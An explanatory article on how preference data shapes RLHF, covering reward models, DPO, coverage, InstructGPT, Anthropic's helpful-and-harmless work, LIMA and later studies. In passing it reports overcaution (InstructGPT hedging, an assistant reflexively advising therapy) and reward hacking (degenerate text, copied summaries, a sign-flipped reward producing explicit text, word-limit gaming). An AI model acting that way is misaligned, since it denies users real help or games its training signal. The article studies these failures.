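# How Preference Data Shapes Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

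## How a language model is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers apply it late in training, to a model that can already produce fluent text, and it became widely known through the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The data consists of preference pairs, each containing one instruction (the request to the model, together with any earlier conversation) and two responses, one chosen by a judge and the other rejected. Developers do not have to supply a formula for a good response, because the training signal comes from these pairs. What the model learns therefore depends on which instructions the pairs contain, which responses are compared and who judged them.

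### From continuing text to answering

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the network on a very large body of text until these predictions are good. The model can then generate text by adding one predicted token after another, but this text only continues what came before and need not answer anything. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the calendar type of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had several kinds of further training, including RLHF, also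 named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the basic question-and-answer format. People or other language models write example responses to instructions, and developers continue next-token training on these examples. Before this stage, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions about capitals, whereas afterwards it will normally answer that the capital is Paris.

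Imitation improves quality only indirectly, though. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that the imitation objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also trains the model to reproduce poor examples along with good ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add that good demonstrations are expensive, and that qualities such as tone or politeness often have no single correct response to demonstrate.

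### Why people compare instead of scoring

Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase a number, called the reward, so in principle it could aim at quality directly. In a video game, the reward can be the score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for the quality of a summary. ROUGE, a common automatic measure, counts overlap with a human-written summary, and critics have found that it matches human judgement poorly. However, people can often read two summaries and pick the better one, even if they could not write the formula or perhaps even the ideal summary.

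Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and advises checking a current source. The judge preferred the second response, which gives the more recent name but is also much longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these differences led to the choice.

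Labellers can score each response, for example out of ten, or choose between responses. In an early version of the work reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried scores but abandoned them because two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the model's changing output. A comparison avoids both problems but does not record how much better the chosen response was.

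### The pipeline

Starting from a supervised fine-tuned model, RLHF has four steps. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise posts from the website Reddit, followed them in this form:

1. **Sample responses.** For each post they gathered summaries from several sources: the model in its current state, the supervised model it started from, the original human-written summaries and some simpler baselines.
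2. **Collect comparisons.** Labellers read the post and two summaries and picked the better one. The dataset that the team released holds 64,832 such comparisons.
3. **Train a reward model.** This is a second network that takes an instruction and a response and returns one number. It starts as a copy of the supervised model, with a new final layer for the score, and training adjusts it until the chosen summary tends to score above the rejected one.
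4. **Optimise the policy.** The policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. It writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts probability towards the kinds that score well.

The team could then sample from the improved policy and go round again. OpenAI's InstructGPT later applied the same sequence to general instructions.

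The third step exists because human judgement is scarce. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the policy produced two million responses in a training run, but people provided at most 60,000 labels. The reward model therefore scored far more responses than people did, and most of those responses had no human label that could correct a wrong score.

### Where the method came from

The modern method was developed on simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. They had human judges compare pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of the system's behaviour. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to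 do backflips and land upright, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. The judges gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Labellers saw the opening of a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. When the goal was vivid description, human judges preferred the continuations of a model tuned on 5,000 of these choices to those of the original model 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well, and Stiennon and colleagues returned to it with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. Judges preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised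 model ten times its size. Some of the gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their preference rate by about five points, but judges still preferred the summaries of a larger feedback model in about 65% of comparisons.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model has to turn choices into numbers, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write $x$ for the instruction, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The model gives the probability that a judge prefers the first response as

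$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. With $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $D$ for the dataset, that means minimising

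$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose the reward model gives one response a score of 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the judge prefers the first response. If the judge chooses the first, the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the label favors the second response instead, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31. The slope of the loss also increases in size from 0.27 to 0.73, so the unexpected label has nearly three times as much effect on the scores as the expected one. This larger effect helps correct the model when its prediction is wrong, but it does harm when the label itself is wrong.

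If 73 out of 100 judges prefer the first response, the loss on their votes is lowest when its score is about 1 higher than the second's. The gap between two scores measures how reliably judges pick one response over the other. A small improvement that everyone notices can therefore produce a larger gap than an important one that half the judges miss. The formula also assumes that a single number per response accounts for every choice, which may not hold for real groups of people.

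Only differences enter the formula, and this has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Add 100 to both scores, making them 101.5 and 100.5. Numerator and denominator both gain a factor of $e^{100}$, the factor cancels, and the prediction is still 73% and the loss still 0.31. In general, for any constant $c(x)$ that depends on the instruction alone,

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

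The constant can be different for every instruction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by such a constant. If a poem scores 1.5 and a piece of tax advice scores 0.5, the poem was not necessarily the better response, because no judge compared the two. Developers often set a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

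### What the policy is trained to maximise

Raising the score alone would be a mistake. When Ziegler and colleagues did this in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which RLHF starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

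Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

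This objective has an exact solution. For one instruction, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the definition into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

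The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If the reference model gives equal probability to the two responses with rewards 1.5 and 0.5, the best policy favours the first by 2.7 to 1 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 to 1 when $\beta = 0.1$. A low $\beta$ therefore turns a modest difference in score into near certainty, whether or not the score was right. This raises the risk of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after true quality stops improving. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. Adding a constant to every reward for the instruction again has no effect, because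 it multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor.

Computing $\pi^*$ directly is impractical, because $Z(x)$ sums over every text the model could write. PPO approaches the optimum by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it, direct preference optimization (DPO), which begins by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

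The awkward term depends only on the instruction. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, so the term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference exactly as the added 100 did. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, gives a loss with no separate reward model in it:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

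When training starts from the reference model, both ratios are 1, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. Training then widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. For a pair's loss to fall to 0.31 with $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must grow by the same factor of 22,000.

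DPO and the pipeline with a reward model are designed to reach the same optimum, but they train on different text. In the pipeline, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and the reward model scores them. Standard DPO generates no responses during training and uses only a fixed set of preference pairs.

### Instruction coverage and response coverage

The reward model's loss is averaged over the pairs in the dataset, while the policy's objective is averaged over the instructions the policy receives and the responses it writes. Good performance on the dataset guarantees little about how well the reward model will score the policy's responses unless the two sets of data are similar, and they can differ in two ways.

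Instruction coverage is how well the instructions in the data represent those the model will receive in use. Suppose the pairs are all about recipes and travel plans, and a user wants help with a letter of condolence. The reward model will still score any draft, but the score will reflect what a grieving family would want to read only as far as what the model learned from recipes and travel plans also applies to condolence letters.

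Response coverage is how well the compared responses represent those the policy may come to produce. Suppose the data contain many requests for a pancake recipe, but every response is a short recipe that works, and the judges chose the clearer one in each pair. Later in training, the policy writes a four-page recipe or one that leaves out the flour. The data include the request, but no pair shows what people think of such a response. Theorists measure this kind of mismatch with the coverage coefficient.

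Christiano and colleagues saw the effect of poor response coverage in the video game Pong. When they gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, the learned reward captured just part of the game. In some runs the system learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Comparisons gathered throughout training would have included clips of those rallies, and a judge could have preferred other clips.

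### Where the standard of quality comes from

Neither loss contains a term for helpfulness, truth or politeness. If the chosen and rejected responses are swapped in every pair, the same reward-model loss is minimised by $-r$ instead of $r$, and the optimiser will then train the model towards what the judges disliked just as efficiently. Something similar happened by accident to Ziegler and colleagues, when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward while still holding the model to natural language. They had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and noticed only when training had finished.

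Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation model, trained on 60,000 labels, copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time on news articles. The copying was not caused by a bug. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true and quick to check. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones on 84% of those articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the quality they had wanted the model to learn differed from the quality their labellers had judged.

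## What training on preferences has contributed to language models

Lambert credits RLHF with enabling the success of ChatGPT. A stronger claim is that RLHF is the foundation of alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act as people intend. The historical record is not enough to settle either claim, because OpenAI never released a version of ChatGPT without preference training for comparison. But researchers can measure how much preference training improves a pretrained model, and test whether a good prompt or a set of demonstrations would have done as well.

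### InstructGPT

The best-known evidence comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT at three sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 instructions, most of them written by a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 instructions. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, far more than a single choice would. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the PPO stage used 31,000 instructions with no human labels.

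Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT had learned from demonstrations as well as preferences, and GPT-3 had neither kind of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, although people often cite it that way. At equal size, labellers chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt, the figure fell to 71%, so prompting alone closed part of the gap.

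Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model that had only the supervised stage comes closest to isolating the effect of RLHF. Labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time, and contractors who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way. This comparison doesn't show what the team would have achieved by putting the same effort into more demonstrations. The preference stage had its own 33,000 labelled instructions and used about twelve times as much computation as the supervised stage, although the two together used less than 2% of the computation needed to pretrain GPT-3.

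Other improvements were less consistent. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, though the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. These comparisons are again with plain GPT-3, so the differences include any effect of training on demonstrations.

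When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Two tests of social bias showed no improvement. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to put helpfulness first, which produced a model that followed instructions more reliably, including harmful ones.

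RLHF also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, an effect that researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the PPO stage reversed most of the decline. InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came from their guidelines, which told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

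### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The InstructGPT team left the refusal of harmful requests for later work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), made harmlessness a separate training target. Crowdworkers talked with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and saw two responses at each turn. Some workers asked for help and chose the better response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* response, which the team treated as the rejected one.

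A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Each model had learned a rule that tended to favor the worse answer in the other set. For example, if judges always reward the fuller answer, a detailed robbery plan scores above a refusal. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to tell the cases apart, and larger ones did so more easily. Policies trained with these reward models were helpful and much harder to provoke into harmful responses than policies trained on helpfulness alone.

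Early versions of the assistant trained by Bai and colleagues told users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of displeasure. This behavior came from the preference data. A flat refusal was enough to earn a high harmlessness score, and because workers had picked out the worst responses, the comparisons contained little about what an excellent response to a harmful request would look like. Bai and colleagues had wanted the assistant to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining the problem and trying to talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the behavior by training on a larger share of helpfulness instructions.

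After RLHF, the small models did worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the test gave them no worked examples, but scored about the same as before when it did. This suggests that RLHF made existing knowledge easier to draw out. Results on a programming test also support this explanation. RLHF on conversations with almost no code raised the largest code model's score, but the original model scored slightly higher still when its prompt included a couple of code examples. The small models may have done worse because nearly all the comparisons showed responses from 52-billion-parameter models, which the small models' own responses rarely resemble.

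Bai and colleagues isolated the effect of preference data by training two policies with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first dataset came from their early models, while two thirds of the second came from improved models, including some already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the second dataset, and the comparisons caused this gain because nothing else differed.

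Bai and colleagues also asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or concentrates the model on behaviours it already has. They noticed that during much of training the reward rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. One would expect this when the policy moves by a small amount $\delta$, because the reward then changes in proportion to $\delta$ and the divergence in proportion to $\delta^2$. They conjectured that training in this range only refocuses the model on existing behaviours.

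### The case for a thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, took this idea much further. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 demonstrations without any preference training. Three quarters of the demonstrations came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the team wrote most of the rest.

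Crowdworkers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's responses equal or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These are strong results for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, but they count ties in LIMA's favour. The crowdworkers strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases and Claude in 54%.

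The larger problem is that these systems were built on different pretrained models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of pretraining. Only Alpaca 65B shared LIMA's pretrained model, and it did worse than LIMA despite having 52,000 examples. That is good evidence that careful demonstrations work better than numerous ones, but neither model had any preference training.

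Human preferences also entered LIMA indirectly. Zhou and colleagues took the top answer to each Stack Exchange question if readers had given it a score of at least 10, then filtered the answers for style. Training a smaller model on unfiltered answers instead of filtered ones lowered its average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA was weakest on safety, for which it had only 13 training examples. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it tended to fail when that intent was implicit.

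*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tests the claim about abilities directly. It compares two versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples each, one on LIMA's examples and the other on examples of a single task. The task-specific version did far better when the task was school mathematics or questions that require several linked facts. So fine-tuning can improve more than conversational style. This is evidence against calling alignment "superficial", but it does not support RLHF, because both versions learned from demonstrations.

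Lambert writes that later work repeatedly found that strong models could not easily do without RLHF, although many papers after ChatGPT had reported that limited fine-tuning could approximate it. He attributes this to supervised fine-tuning pushing the model towards particular next tokens, whereas RLHF rates whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the best policy only reweights responses that the reference model could already produce, which is nearly what Zhou and colleagues propose. Reweighting can still change a model greatly. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the reference model gives once in a million tries needs a score only about 1.4 above the alternatives to appear half the time. Pretraining may therefore supply nearly all of a model's abilities but leave the useful behaviour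 too rare for users to see.

### What rankings leave out

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that collecting more preference data may not be enough to select the best of a model's existing abilities, even if the judges never make a mistake.

They treat a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, and post-training as learning which strategy to use for each request. Suppose the model cannot tell three equally common requests apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The numbers below, chosen to fit their opening example, give the true value of each strategy on each request.

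| Strategy | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C is the best strategy, but a perfect judge never ranks it first. The judge ranks the strategies A, C, B on the first two requests and B, C, A on the third. Earlier theoretical work had shown that standard RLHF amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that, with three options, gives two points for first place and one for second. A therefore gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so RLHF selects A.

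A better algorithm would not help if it still used only rankings. If C's value were 0.1 instead of 0.9 on every request, all the rankings would stay the same, but C's total would fall to 0.3 and A would then be the best choice. The algorithm would behave the same way in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one, however many comparisons it collected.

The general theorem covers any pretrained model with $m$ strategies and any algorithm that learns only from rankings. For each such combination there is some measure of value $u$ for which

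$$\frac{\text{average value of the best model that training could reach}}{\text{average value of the model that training produces}} \;\ge\; \Omega(\sqrt{m}).$$

$\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of", so quadrupling the number of strategies doubles the guaranteed shortfall. The proof sorts requests into groups that every reachable model would treat almost alike, then chooses a measure of value under which each group needs a different strategy.

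The theorem assumes ideal data, with noiseless comparisons of every pair of strategies on every request, available at any time during training. Hiring better judges or collecting fresh labels therefore wouldn't avoid the result. The assumptions about the model are more debatable. They are that post-training can't create new strategies, and that there are far more possible requests than the model has strategies or internal categories. The theorem is also a worst-case result, proving that a bad objective exists for every model but not that politeness, clarity or any other real goal is one.

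Noise in judges' votes can help. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the split in the votes shows how far apart two scores are, which a clean ranking does not. If judges' errors follow that formula, training on preferences can find the best policy. But Zhao and colleagues note that developers cannot readily verify this, and that the result fails under a slightly different rule, in which judges choose the first response with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 then produce a 90% vote, and so do values of 0.09 and 0.01. The votes therefore do not show how much the choice of response matters for each request, and the guaranteed shortfall grows to $\Omega(m)$.

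Adding a small number of actual scores to the comparisons removes most of the shortfall. Zhao and colleagues cite a method from voting theory that keeps it below a fixed constant with a number of scores that grows only as $\log^2 m$. In practice, judges might flag especially bad responses or record how much better the chosen one was. This brings back some of the problems with inconsistent scales that led early researchers to prefer comparisons.

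Zhao and colleagues think the problem is most serious for reasoning. A model that backtracks, or checks and revises its own steps, is like strategy C: a little tedious on easy problems and valuable on hard ones. They took 50 problems, found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro which was better. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the judge was a language model and the test, which used only correct answers, left out cases where a model needs backtracking to get the answer right.

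### Beside verifiable rewards and AI feedback

For mathematics and code, developers can now also get rewards from a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. By 2026, Lambert was describing post-training as a combination of supervised fine-tuning for format and basic instruction-following, preference training for style and qualities that are hard to quantify, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks a program can check. RLHF, which drew most of the attention in early 2023, is now one part of post-training.

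Preference judgements can also come from a language model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), human comparisons still train the initial helpful model, but a language model provides the feedback on harmlessness.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows this division of labour unusually clearly, because the Nvidia team trained in separate stages and published scores after each one. They started from Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained their reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, about 46,000 of them from public datasets with human annotations. To make further pairs without human judges, they had one language model answer an instruction and a stronger one answer a slightly off-topic rewrite of it, then marked the second response as rejected.

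Training began with RLHF, then used verifiable rewards for instruction-following, mathematics, code and software repair. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer either directly or after a long chain of reasoning. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge the quality of responses, while IFEval checks whether responses follow explicit constraints, such as a word limit. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

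| After this stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction-following rewards | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics rewards | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| All stages | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

The 20-point rise on ArenaHard is to be expected from RLHF. The rise on LiveCodeBench is more surprising, because the team had removed competitive programming and mathematics from the RLHF instructions, yet the RLHF stage produced more than two thirds of the model's total gain on that test. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to shorter, less repetitive reasoning, which is more likely to reach an answer before the model hits its length limit. The preference judgements may not account for all of it, because this stage also limited responses to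 12,000 tokens and gave low scores to unfinished ones.

This only appears to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who expect preference data to suppress careful reasoning. Wang and colleagues normally hid the chain of reasoning from the reward model and scored only the final answer, so the model could backtrack without being penalized, provided that it finished in time.

The results also show where preferences are a poor guide. When the team kept mathematics problems in the RLHF stage in an early experiment, AIME scores fell by 2%. IFEval fell by more than 20 points after RLHF, partly because the reward model gave higher scores to qualities that conflicted with strict constraints. Training with verifiable rewards more than recovered the loss, but these rewards can favour poor responses that meet the constraints. For example, a program that counts words gives full marks to a terrible 299-word summary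 when the limit is 300. In early experiments, training on such rewards lowered response quality as judged on ArenaHard.

For the models that always reason before answering, Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two signals. A response that breaks a constraint, such as a length limit, gets a reward of 0, however well written it is. A response that meets every constraint gets 1 plus a bonus between 0 and 1 that increases with how highly the reward model scores it compared with other responses to the same instruction.

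## Choosing the instructions

Developers need instructions at two points in RLHF, first to create preference pairs and then to give the policy more to answer during optimisation. Instructions for preference pairs are expensive because someone has to judge the responses, whereas optimisation needs no new labels and can use millions of instructions. At both points, the choice of instructions determines which subjects the model practises. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes writing instructions as one of the main current uses of paid human work in post-training.

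### Where instructions come from

Records of real use contain requests that a professional writer might never think of. They also over-represent the people who already use the product and the tasks it already does well, because users tend to stop asking for things that fail. Ouyang and colleagues took most of InstructGPT's instructions from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try its models, and left out requests from customers' finished products. They kept at most 200 instructions per user and removed those that shared a long opening with another, which limited the influence of a few heavy users. Over 96% of the data was in English. The researchers also told labellers to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear. That probably made the labels more reliable, but it removed some of the vague requests that a deployed model has to handle.

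Developers can pay people to write the kinds of instructions that user traffic lacks. People rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues had labellers write the first set. They invented tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote others to match uses described in applications to OpenAI's waiting list. Invented tasks may be tidier than real ones, though, since the writer has no problem to solve. Specialist work is also expensive and slow to arrange. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 for preference data as a smaller one, and says that developers must book work on mathematics or programming weeks ahead.

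Public datasets are cheap, but researchers built many of them around tasks that a program can score, such as classification. Others reflect where they came from. A set of Reddit posts, for example, contains the questions people like to ask strangers in public.

Language models can also write instructions or alter existing ones. Lambert gives the example of taking "Write me a short poem about a goldfish" and adding the constraint that each sentence must start with the letter g. The developer gets a model to respond to both versions, and marks the response to the original as rejected. This method is cheap and can produce many instructions of one type. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists 271,409 pairs for its open 8-billion-parameter model, of which 65,530 (24%) came from adding constraints to existing instructions. Real users probably make such requests far less often.

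### InstructGPT's instructions by use

Ouyang and colleagues published an unusually clear breakdown of their traffic. Contractors sorted the customer instructions in the reward model's dataset by use:

| Use | Share |
|---|---:|
| Generation | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
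| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

Generation and brainstorming make up about 57% of this traffic, while classification and question answering make up about 18%. Public collections of language tasks had roughly the opposite emphasis, and Ouyang and colleagues tested how much this mattered. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two such collections, FLAN and T0, and compared the two resulting models with their own supervised model, which was trained on about 13,000 instructions. On customers' requests, labellers preferred the FLAN model to the supervised model only 30% of the time, and the T0 model 27% of the time.

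The example responses differed along with the instructions, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of instruction coverage. The supervised model also had an advantage because the test requests came from the same kind of traffic as its training data. A developer would hope to gain this advantage by collecting real requests, and here it outweighed a difference of more than seventy to one in the number of examples.

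The shares reflect how people experimented with OpenAI's models before ChatGPT existed, and the table has no category for programming, so it is a poor guide to what people ask for now. Comparable information about newer models is hard to find. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

### How a mixture weights its sources

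Developers without their own traffic usually combine public preference datasets. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on a mixture from RLHFlow, an open-source RLHF project. They list eight sources:

| Source | Main content | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following and truthfulness, judged by GPT-4 | 340,025 | 42.7% |
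| UltraInteract | Complex reasoning tasks | 161,927 | 20.3% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness part) | Conversations judged by people | 115,396 | 14.5% |
| SHP | Reddit discussions | 93,301 | 11.7% |
| HelpSteer | Responses rated by people on several qualities | 37,131 | 4.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety and helpfulness, judged by experts | 26,874 | 3.4% |
| Capybara | Conversations of several turns | 14,811 | 1.9% |
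| Orca | Conversations judged by GPT-4 | 6,926 | 0.9% |

The counts add up to 796,391. If $n_k$ is the number of pairs from source $k$, $n$ is the total and $L_k$ is the average loss on that source, the loss that training minimises is

$$L(r) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, L_k(r).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a 73% chance on every PKU-SafeRLHF pair, for a loss of 0.31. If it did no better than guessing on these pairs, at 50%, their loss would rise by 0.38, to 0.69, but the average over the whole mixture would rise by only 0.013. Lowering the loss on UltraFeedback by 0.03 would offset that, because UltraFeedback has nearly thirteen times as many pairs. Where the two sources favor different scores, training will therefore lower the loss on UltraFeedback slightly even if the loss on the safety pairs rises a lot.

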